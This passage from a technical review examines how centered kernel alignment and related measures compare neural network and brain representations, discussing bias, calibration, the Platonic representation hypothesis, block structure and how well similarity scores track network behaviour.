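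Murphy and colleagues used brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. For three participants, they used responses to 720 images recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels. Each participant's primary visual cortex (V1) had between 839 and 1,104 voxels, so there were more features than examples. For another three participants, they used responses to 1,854 images recorded with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. They compared these recordings with the layers of two convolutional classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, under three conditions: the images in the correct order, the recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, and random numbers in place of the recordings.

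Standard CKA gave high scores even to random numbers. It scored real fMRI data only slightly higher with the images in the correct order than with them shuffled, and it scored MEG data the same either way. Debiased CKA was about zero for random data, shuffled data and correctly ordered MEG data, and small but positive for correctly ordered fMRI data. Only debiased CKA reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas match early network layers best and later areas match later layers. Its score for V1 fell gradually as more of the images were shuffled.

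Standard CKA gave shuffled recordings different scores from random numbers, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that it partly detects a general structure typical of brain responses. A simpler explanation is that real recordings have far fewer effective dimensions than voxels, because neighbouring voxels tend to vary together. Shuffling the images does not change this. If 1,000 voxels had an effective dimension of 50, the chance level for comparing two such layers on 720 images would drop from 0.58 to 0.06. The team also generated random numbers with each voxel's mean and standard deviation, and these scored the same as plain random numbers. This fits the simpler explanation, because matching each voxel separately does not reproduce the correlations between voxels.

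### Centered kernel distance

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study a measure that uses the same three HSIC terms as CKA but adds and subtracts them instead of dividing. With each kernel matrix divided by its number of neurons, centered kernel distance (CKD) is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L).$$

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so unbiased estimates of the three terms give an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{CKD}^2$. The unbiased HSIC formula above is enough when a study records every neuron. When a study samples neurons, $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)$ and $\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)$ also include comparisons of each neuron with itself, which bias them upwards. The CKD estimator also leaves out these self-comparisons.

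For CKA, Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists. Suppose all neurons in one system respond to stimuli according to the same curve, $\varphi_1$. In the other system, each neuron has the curve $\varphi_1$ with probability $q$ and otherwise an unrelated curve, $\varphi_2$. The true CKA is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{2q^2 - 2q + 1}}.$$

If we record $N$ neurons from the second system, the only information about $q$ in the data is the number of neurons that have the curve $\varphi_1$. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in $q$ of degree at most $N$. The true CKA is not a polynomial in $q$, so no estimator of it can be unbiased over a whole range of values of $q$. The same example rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance, which is $2 - 2\sqrt q$ here. A similar argument applies to sampling images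 if we mix two kinds of image in an unknown proportion.

Xiong and colleagues, following Chun and colleagues (2025), show that sampling neurons can bias CKA downwards. In the example with two matrices of random numbers, the direction of the bias depends on what is being sampled. If the $p$ features are the whole of each layer and the images are a sample, the layers are unrelated, so the true CKA is 0 and a score of 0.91 is far too high. If instead the 100 images are the full set of interest and the 1,000 features are a sample from a much larger population, the same score is too low. With unlimited features, both Gram matrices would become multiples of the identity, so the true CKA is 1. Artificial networks usually fit the first case because every unit is available. Brain studies sample both neurons and images, and the value that CKA approaches can depend on which sample grows faster, a problem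 that CKD does not have.

Xiong and colleagues also give a bound on the variance of the CKD estimate. For $M$ stimuli and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons, let $\epsilon = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y$. The variance of the estimated $\mathrm{CKD}^2$ is then at most a constant times

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2.$$

The dimension of the stimulus space does not affect this rate, so complex photographs do not require exponentially more data than simple patterns. With 1,000 stimuli and 50 neurons per system, $\epsilon$ is 0.041. Doubling the stimuli reduces it only to 0.0405, but doubling the neurons reduces it to 0.021. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of stimuli and neurons about equal, unless one costs much more to record than the other. They did not try to find a tight constant, so the bound shows how errors shrink with more data but not how large they are in a given study.

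Researchers measured how the estimates varied in random networks, in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and in recordings from three visual areas (V1, V4 and IT) of two macaques. In the trained networks and the monkeys, adding only stimuli or only neurons eventually stopped reducing the variance, as the theory predicts. In the networks, the variance scaled similarly on ImageNet photographs and on images from a macaque study. CKA's variance followed no such consistent pattern.

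The team then ranked ten systems (four networks and six monkey recordings) by their similarity to one another. Small-sample rankings were closer to the full-sample ranking with CKD than with CKA. This advantage may come partly from CKD's sensitivity to differences in overall scale, which CKA removes. That sensitivity also makes CKD a poor choice when scale is arbitrary. For example, doubling a layer's activations leaves the CKA between the old and new versions at 1 but makes their CKD positive.

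Neurons also respond differently each time an animal sees the same image. The estimator remains unbiased with one presentation per image if this noise is independent across neurons. If the noise is correlated, removing the bias requires a modified estimator and two presentations per image.

### Permutation calibration

Debiasing formulas apply to one measure at a time. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* instead describes a procedure that works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

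1. Compute the score for the correctly matched examples.
2. Shuffle the examples of one network and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Pool all the scores, including the original one, and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of them do not exceed.
4. If the original score $s$ is above $\tau$, report $(s-\tau)/(s_{\max}-\tau)$, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. Otherwise report 0.

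Shuffling preserves each layer's width and internal correlations, so the shuffled scores are what chance alone produces with these activations. In the earlier example with $\rho = 0.5$, the score was 0.932 and the chance average was 0.909. Using that average in place of $\tau$ gives $0.023/0.091 \approx 0.25$, the true CKA. The actual procedure gives a slightly lower value because $\tau$ lies above the average. In tests on synthetic data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

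Calibration can also correct for the search over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs to compare, so their highest score will tend to be larger even if all the layers are unrelated. The correction applies each shuffle to all layers at once, records the highest score from each shuffle, and calibrates the observed maximum against those maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still leaves the result too high.

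### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis because they think the networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In their main test, they gave photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each photograph and its caption, they found the $k$ most similar examples in each model and calculated what fraction the two models shared. Better language models had more of this nearest-neighbour overlap with vision models.

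More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so chance could produce a similar trend in some measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the test on 1,024 image–caption pairs with 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the best-matching layers for each model pair. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. The Procrustes row covers a subset of 48 pairs.

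| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neighbour overlap keeps its trend because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for $k = 10$, regardless of width. Debiased CKA still had a clear trend before calibration, probably because it corrects for width but not for choosing the best layers. Gaussian CKA with a small $\sigma$, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, showed no similarity after calibration. From these results, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concludes that models converge on which examples are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.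 This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours.

All 204 pairs of vision and language models were significantly more similar than chance under both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the calibrated CKA scores do not show that the two kinds of model are unrelated. Calibration weakened the increase in similarity with capability, but for linear CKA a correlation of 0.45 remains. With only 12 language models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance, but it is not good evidence that the trend is gone.

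Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a real trend. The layer pair with the highest real score may not have the highest chance score. Suppose one pair scores 0.40 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.35 with a chance level of 0.35. Calibrating the maximum compares the highest score, 0.40, with the highest chance level, 0.35, and gives $0.05/0.65 \approx 0.08$. Calibrating the first pair alone gives $0.30/0.90 \approx 0.33$. If larger models have more layers with a high effective dimension, the chance threshold rises with model size even when the similarity of the best-matching layers is real.

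For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated CKA trend with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so those two correlations are weak evidence about language models in general, but the objection to calibrating a maximum does not depend on them. Fixing the layer also has a drawback, because the middle layers of two networks may not perform corresponding functions.

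The evidence from neighbours is also disputed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to a million and found that the trend with language performance weakened. Overlap of around 1% can still be far above chance in such a large set, but the paper describes this as partial, coarse agreement rather than convergence. Shi and colleagues reply that the test had also become stricter, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of about a thousand examples but the nearest 0.001% of a million. When they increased $k$ in proportion to the number of examples, the overlap stayed nearly stable in the settings they tested, including a preregistered one with sentence encoders.

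*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap also differ in more than scale. CKA compares the sizes of similarities, while neighbour overlap uses only their order. If one network stretched large distances more than small ones, every example would keep its neighbours but CKA could fall. To separate the two differences, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all examples. It finds convergence there too and takes this as evidence of shared global structure. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each example to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result.

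The trend in neighbour overlap therefore remains after calibration on about a thousand examples, but the trend in CKA does not when one calibrates the best-matching layers. Whether models also converge in overall geometry depends on which layers one compares, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

### Noise and sample size in training

The amount and quality of training data can change how similar two networks really are, and no correction to the score should remove that effect. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate, noisy datasets for the same task. They measured how well the nearest neighbours in one network predict those in the other, so their results do not directly concern CKA.

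In a two-layer linear network, they could calculate the similarity exactly under some simplifying assumptions. Let $\alpha$ be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let $S$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of the training labels. The correlation between what the two networks learn is

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}} \ \text{ for } \alpha > 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha S}{S + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \ \text{ for } \alpha < 1.$$

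With equal amounts of signal and noise ($S = 1$), the correlation is 0.17 at $\alpha = 0.5$, falls to 0 at $\alpha = 1$, and rises to 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.8 at $\alpha = 5$. Around $\alpha = 1$, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training label, including its noise. Fitting the noise requires large weights along input directions that barely vary in the training data. Each network's labels have different noise, so the networks' weights differ most along these directions.

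Umar and Laio found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks and in classification tasks with real data. Less noise always increased the similarity between networks, but more training data could reduce it. Networks that made fewer errors on new data were not always more similar to each other. These experiments do not refute the Platonic hypothesis, because it concerns much larger models trained on different kinds of data.

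## What an alignment score says about a network's behaviour

A CKA score describes only the geometry of activations, even when it is free of bias and sampling error. Researchers often use it to infer behaviour, for instance that two layers do the same job or that two networks would make similar mistakes. They had reason to doubt such inferences when a small group of images turned out to cause an odd pattern in large networks.

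### Block structure

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to its output. They computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers within each network and plotted the scores as a map with one row and one column per layer. In wide or deep networks, the map contained a large square of very high scores, which they called block structure, spanning many consecutive layers in the later part of the network. It appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied. Narrower networks also developed it when they had less training data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its training set. Finite-sample bias was not the cause, because the scores used the unbiased HSIC estimate.

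The team could delete some of the layers in a block with hardly any loss of accuracy, which suggests that these layers may do very little, although a ResNet's shortcuts carry the signal past any deleted layer. But layers inside the blocks were unlike those of any other network, even one with the same architecture and different starting weights, while layers outside the blocks were often similar across networks.

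Within a block, the first principal component explained a large share of the variance. When one component dominates each of two layers, their linear CKA approaches $(u_1^\top v_1)^2$, the squared correlation between those components. Removing the first component from the activations nearly eliminated the block.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then looked for the images responsible for that component. A few images had scores on it that were orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images looked alike. In one ResNet they all had blue backgrounds, and in a second, trained from different starting weights, they had white ones. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three networks examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

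Dominant images also produced activation vectors much longer than the median. To check that background colour was responsible, the team filled whole images with the colour of a photograph's top left pixel. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the blue photographs had, while plain white ones had much less effect. In the second network it was the other way round. Randomly changing the colours of training images weakened the blocks. Penalising a dominant first component during training removed them without reducing accuracy on new images, so the networks did not need that component to classify well.

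### Why a few images can dominate

A few images with long activation vectors can dominate a CKA score. Suppose a layer gives 990 of 1,000 images vectors of length 1, spread evenly over 20 directions. The other ten images, the dominant ones, have vectors of length 10, all pointing in a single other direction. The Gram matrix entry is at most 1 for two ordinary images but 100 for two dominant images. CKA multiplies the corresponding entries of two such matrices, so if both layers have the same dominant images, each pair of them adds 10,000 to the numerator, while a pair of ordinary images adds at most 1. After centring, the ten dominant images account for half of the layer's variance but 95% of the squared norm of its Gram matrix.

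If a second layer has the same ten dominant images but unrelated activations for the other 990, CKA is still about 0.95. Without the ten images, it would be about 0.02. Two networks with different sets of ten dominant images have a CKA of only about 0.05, even if their activations are the same for every image that is dominant in neither. The example reproduces both properties of block structure, high scores within a network and low scores between networks. In both cases, the score misrepresents how similar the layers' activations are for nearly all of the images.

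Nguyen and colleagues found that the RBF and cosine kernels gave weaker blocks than the linear kernel but were still sensitive to the dominant images. Leaving those images out removed the blocks with every kernel they tried.

### Moving part of the data

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived a general result about this sensitivity. Copy a centred activation matrix $X$, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the examples where they are, and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction $v$. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between $X$ and the copy approaches

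$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{s}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $m$ is the mean activation vector of the examples that stay, $s$ is the average squared length over all examples, and $D$ is the effective dimension from the previous section.

Their proof expands every inner product, but there is a shorter route. Once $c$ is very large, the shift outweighs everything else in the copy. Its centred example Gram matrix is then close to $c^2aa^\top$, where $a_i$ is $-(1-\rho)$ for examples that stay and $\rho$ for examples that move. With $K = XX^\top$, CKA becomes

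$$\frac{a^\top K a}{\|K\|_F\,\|a\|^2}, \qquad a^\top K a = \Big\|\sum_i a_i x_i\Big\|^2 = n^2\rho^2\|m\|^2.$$

The formula follows from $\|a\|^2 = n\rho(1-\rho)$ and $\|K\|_F = ns/\sqrt D$.

The result does not depend on the direction $v$. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to $v$, the shift has no effect on the network's output, yet it lowers CKA as much as the same shift in any other direction. Similarly, if a linear classifier separates two groups by the value of $w^\top x$ and $v$ is at right angles to $w$, then $w^\top(x + cv) = w^\top x$, so every example stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it.

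Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with 10,000 points in each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes. Moving one cube away from the other quickly brought both linear and Gaussian CKA below 0.2. For these data, the formula gives a limit of 0.11 for linear CKA. Gaussian CKA did not change when $\sigma$ was 0.2 times the median distance, because it then depends only on close neighbours, and points within a cube had not moved relative to each other.

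Davari and colleagues then used a convolutional network's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, from the layer before the output. A linear classifier classified about 91% of the images correctly. They moved the activations for one category at a time in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved activations quickly fell towards zero, although the same classifier still worked on both.

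Moving a single image's activation can also bring the score close to zero, but only if it moves very far. With 10,000 images and an effective dimension of 20, moving one activation by 47 times the typical activation length in an otherwise unused direction lowers CKA to about 0.7. If the activations of 100 images move together, each needs to move only 4.7 times that length. Groups of images with something in common, such as a blue background, are therefore a more realistic concern than isolated outliers.

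Whether these drops are errors depends on the purpose of the comparison. The distances between categories have changed, and a measure of geometry should reflect that. But a low score is not evidence that the next layer can no longer perform its function.

### Changing the score on purpose

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA maps. They started from a trained network and minimised the sum of two losses. The first kept the outputs close to those of the original network, and the second penalised differences between the network's CKA map and a target map. Whenever accuracy on validation images fell too far, the procedure gave the second loss less weight.

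The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, in percent, before and after the change:

| Target | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, Gaussian CKA | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4 | 84.3 | 85.2 |

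Raising the scores reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Lowering them reduced it more in some cases. With a narrower Gaussian kernel ($\sigma$ at 0.4 times the median distance), accuracy dropped to 81.7%. The team also gave networks maps shaped like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, and these networks had accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. They could also replace a wide ResNet's usual map with that of a narrow ResNet and keep accuracy within about 0.6 points of the original.

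Two networks with similar test accuracy can still behave differently, because they may make errors on different images. The loss on outputs makes this less likely here, and the changed networks also did about as well as the original on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images (65.5% to 66.0% on average, compared with 66.0%). The team plotted the last hidden layer of the network with high CKA between all layers and found that training had pushed part of one category far away from everything else. This is the kind of shift that the formula describes, although the optimisation was not explicitly set up to produce it.

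These experiments show that what a network computes does not determine whether its CKA score is high or low. Ordinary training does not optimise a CKA map, so the experiments do not show that published maps are misleading. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloaded models.

### What a high score requires

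Another way to examine a similarity measure is to start with arbitrary numbers, optimise them to raise the score against a fixed layer, and see which of the layer's features they pick up. For linear CKA, the order follows from the gradient. Let $K$ be the fixed layer's centred Gram matrix and $L = YY^\top$ that of the centred synthetic activations $Y$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CKA}}{\partial Y} = \frac{2}{\|K\|_F\|L\|_F}\,(K - \gamma L)\,Y, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\|L\|_F^2}.$$

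If $Y$ has the same principal components as the fixed layer, but with variances $\mu_i$ instead of $\lambda_i$, component $i$ grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda_i - \gamma\mu_i$. For a layer with variances of 100, 30, 10, 3 and 1, and a synthetic $Y$ that starts with equal variances, $\gamma\mu_i$ starts at 28.8 for every component. The first component therefore grows quickly, the second barely grows, and the other three shrink. Those three start to recover only once the first has become large.

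By then, the score is already high. The next table gives the scores of a synthetic dataset that exactly copies only the largest components:

| Components copied | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.953 | 0.833 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.995 | 0.950 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.986 |

A task may depend on the fourth or fifth component, even though CKA can reach 0.9995 without it. Something similar happens in practice. According to Davari and colleagues, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* found that removing low-variance components from a layer hardly changed CKA, even when linear classifiers trained on the remaining activations became significantly less accurate.

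Networks with very different training can also score high. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on the same images with random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was high, but their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful to a linear classifier. Early layers apply only a few operations to the pixels, so large differences between images, such as overall brightness, may determine much of the geometry of the activations in all three networks.

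### CKA as agreement between readouts

There is also a good argument for using CKA to measure what later processing could extract from a layer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that CKA measures the average agreement between linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations, with weights trained to predict some quantity.

To see the connection, pick a random target $z$ with an independent standard normal value for each image. Train a readout of $X$ to predict it by least squares, with a penalty $\kappa$ on the squared size of the weights. The best weights are $(X^\top X + \kappa I)^{-1}X^\top z$. With a strong penalty, this is close to $X^\top z/\kappa$, so the readout's outputs are $XX^\top z/\kappa = Kz/\kappa$. A readout of the second layer gives $Lz/\kappa$. The average inner product of $Kz$ and $Lz$ over random targets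 is $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$, and their average squared lengths are $\|K\|_F^2$ and $\|L\|_F^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(Kz)^\top(Lz)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|Kz\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Lz\|^2}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\|K\|_F\|L\|_F} = \mathrm{CKA}.$$

Without the penalty, each readout's outputs would be the projection of $z$ onto the span of the layer's features, and the same average would give a version of CCA.

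The identity relates a CKA score to an average over random targets, but the targets of interest are rarely random. Suppose the target lies along the fifth component of the five-component layer. A readout of the full layer picks up some of it, but a readout of the three-component copy gives zero for every image, even though the CKA is 0.9995. A CKA score, high or low, therefore does not determine whether two layers agree on a particular task.

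The strong penalty also favours large components, because small weights are enough to read them out. This is why the identity is consistent with Davari and colleagues' results. When part of the data moves far in one direction, a new readout with a strong penalty will depend mostly on that direction, so its outputs change and CKA falls, but the network's existing next layer may ignore that direction completely.

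### Tests against behaviour

If CKA reflects behaviour, pairs of networks with higher scores should behave more alike. Klabunde and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called ReSi to test this for many similarity measures. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, with ten training runs for each combination, which gives 45 pairs of networks to compare. One test computes the rank correlation between the pairs' similarity scores and how close the networks are in accuracy. Another does the same with how close their outputs are on individual examples.

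*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) compares several new measures with 24 existing ones on ReSi. The new measures rescale a layer's centred Gram matrix and add a constant, so that each row gives the probabilities of stepping from one example to another. The multi-scale versions allow several steps within one layer. The alternating diffusion (AD) versions multiply the matrices of several layers, so the score compares whole networks instead of single layers. Each version exists for CKA and for distance correlation, which applies a similar formula to tables of distances.

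The table gives the rank correlations for two language models that classify the sentiment of sentences (BERT and SmolLM2) and for four image classifiers:

| Test and network | CKA | Procrustes | Best existing measure | Best new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.35 (uniformity difference) | 0.43 (AD-CKA) |
| Accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.57 (a Procrustes variant) | 0.58 (AD-CKA) |
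| Accuracy, ResNet18 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 (CKA) | 0.38 (multi-scale CKA) |
| Accuracy, ResNet101 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 (CKA) | 0.18 (multi-scale CKA) |
| Accuracy, VGG11 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.24 (RSA) | 0.32 (AD distance correlation) |
| Accuracy, VGG19 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 (PWCCA) | 0.19 (AD distance correlation) |
| Outputs, BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.56 (similarity of neighbour ranks) | 0.41 (multi-scale distance correlation) |
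| Outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.57 (distance correlation) | 0.74 (AD distance correlation) |

CKA predicted similar outputs reasonably well in the language models. Its predictions of similar accuracy ranged from moderately good to slightly worse than chance. Accuracy is a hard test because training runs of the same architecture usually reach similar accuracies, so much of the ranking may be noise, and because equally accurate networks can make different errors. No existing measure was best for more than one kind of network, and the benchmark's creators had also found that none performed consistently well.

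Many of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Even with 45 independent pairs, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level, and these pairs are not independent because they are drawn from only ten networks. If 24 independent measures had no relationship to behaviour, the highest correlation among them would still be about 0.3 by chance. The AD measures also had an advantage, because Khandait and Gerken used layers from across the network for the accuracy test on language models and only the deepest layers for the output test, apparently because those choices worked best.

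They also tried AD-CKA on the hardest benchmark from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. It compares BERT models that differ in the random seeds for both pretraining and later fine-tuning, and asks whether similarity predicts accuracy on two sets of sentences unlike the training data. Khandait and Gerken report two rank correlations for each set, and the larger ones were:

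| Measure | Antonyms | Numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| CKA | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| PWCCA | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| AD-CKA | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Combining layers seems to help here, but all four measures leave most of the variation unexplained. Comparing two networks' outputs directly is an easier and more accurate way to tell whether they behave alike on a set of inputs. A similarity score is more useful for locating the layers where two networks differ, which neither benchmark tests.

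### Symmetric inputs

When a network's task is symmetric, the example Gram matrix can also change without any change in the network's ability to do the task. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

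The task doesn't determine the first neuron's preferred direction. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, inputs at those four angles each activate one neuron, and the example Gram matrix is the identity. Rotating all the preferred directions by 45 degrees makes each of these inputs activate two neurons at 0.71 and gives neighbouring inputs an inner product of 0.5. Both codes contain the same information, because subtracting the activations of opposite neurons gives the input's coordinates along two axes, from which a linear readout can recover the direction exactly.

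The linear CKA between the two codes is 0.82 for these four inputs. It is 0.94 if the inputs cover the whole circle evenly, so part of the difference comes from the choice of inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that this choice can exaggerate or hide the effect.

They also prove a general version. If a symmetry leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged and the task respects it, a network can apply the symmetry to its inputs before encoding them and do the task equally well, provided its readout is adjusted to match. The Gram matrix stays the same for all inputs only if this change rotates the activations, which it generally does not for neurons that set negative values to zero. In their experiments, codes drifted between these equivalent versions during training, and the codes' Gram matrices drifted too. They also found this in networks trained to encode images.

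This test is stricter than moving part of the data, because the network's code may change only in a way that matches a symmetry of its inputs. The result does not apply if the task breaks the symmetry. Recognising upright letters, for example, depends on which direction is vertical, so two codes that differ by a rotation of the inputs are no longer interchangeable.

### Drift during fine-tuning

Researchers also use CKA and related scores to measure how much further training changes a model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters on a new task. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model produces itself. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than supervised models with the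 same accuracy on the new task.

The team gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original and fine-tuned models to find out whether the models' internal representations had changed too. They compared the activations using CKNNA, a version of CKA that uses only pairs of paragraphs that are close neighbours in both models. The similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The team concluded that reinforcement learning leaves the representation largely intact.

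The scores agree with the difference in forgetting, but they do not establish that drift in the activations causes it or can predict it. The team tested possible predictors in a small network that learned to classify images of clothing and digits and then received further training on the digits alone. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each predictor explained, using a quadratic fit:

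| Change from the original network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities on the new task (KL divergence) | 0.96 |
| Activations, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation. For the same amount of activation change, the small network forgot different amounts depending on the training method, so activation change is a poor general predictor of forgetting.

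Shenfeld and colleagues did not include CKA or CKNNA among these predictors. The two activation distances also respond to rotations, which CKA ignores, so CKA might have done better. Until someone tests this, a drop in CKA during fine-tuning is a reason to examine a model's outputs more closely, but the outputs still need checking when the score is stable.

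## Images that a network treats as equivalent

Synthetic images can also help researchers find out what information a classifier needs. They take a photograph that the network classifies correctly, synthesise an image that matches it in some statistic, and check whether the network puts the new image in the same category. If it does, whatever the statistic leaves out was not necessary for that classification. The statistic can be a feature Gram matrix, which leaves out much of the spatial arrangement, or a layer's whole activation matrix, which leaves out only what the network has discarded by that layer.

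### What a matched pair can show

Suppose a photograph $x$ and a synthetic image $\hat x$ have the same value of a statistic $\phi$. If the network puts them in different categories, its output must depend on something other than $\phi$. If it puts them in the same category, we learn less, because the network may use other information when it is available, and the information in $\phi$ may have been enough here.

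For example, a network could distinguish cats from elephants by two cues. The texture cue $t$ is 1 for fur, −1 for elephant skin and 0 for anything else. The arrangement cue $a$ is 1 if the parts form a cat, −1 if they form an elephant and 0 if they form neither. The network's output is "cat" if $w_t t + w_a a$ is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. The table gives the output of four such networks in three tests.

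| Weights $(w_t, w_a)$ | Scrambled cat ($t=1$, $a=0$) | Cat's shape with elephant skin ($t=-1$, $a=1$) | Cat and elephant built from the same parts ($t=0$, $a=\pm1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | cat | elephant | undecided on both |
| (0.6, 0.4) | cat | elephant | both correct |
| (0.4, 0.6) | cat | cat | both correct |
| (0, 1) | undecided | cat | both correct |

Three of the networks give the same output for the scrambled cat, although two of them use arrangement. Adding the cat with elephant skin still does not distinguish the network that uses only texture from the one that uses both cues but gives texture more weight. Distinguishing those two requires images in which arrangement is the only useful cue. Researchers have run all three kinds of test on real networks.

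A matched pair also does not show that the network uses the matched statistic itself. Gram matrices contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, and matching only the average activation of each filter might have been enough to make the network treat the images as equivalent. Identifying the filters responsible requires tests on single filters.

### Scrambled photographs

The linear classifier that recognised objects from late Gram matrices was a separate model from VGG-19. In *Texture and art with deep neural networks* (2017), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge report the more direct result that VGG itself can still classify texturised photographs (feature-matched scrambles).

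The design of VGG-19 does not force this result. Its last pooling layer has 512 filters at 7 × 7 positions, and the next layer has a separate weight for each of these 25,088 activations. VGG-19 could therefore learn that a filter matters only in the upper half of the image. A ResNet has less freedom, because it averages every filter over the positions before it computes the category scores. If $x_k$ is the column of final activations at position $k$, the scores are

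$$s = W\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k x_k\Big) + b,$$

and shuffling the positions at this layer has no effect on them. A ResNet can use the arrangement of an object's parts only if individual activations already encode it, as they can when their patches are large.

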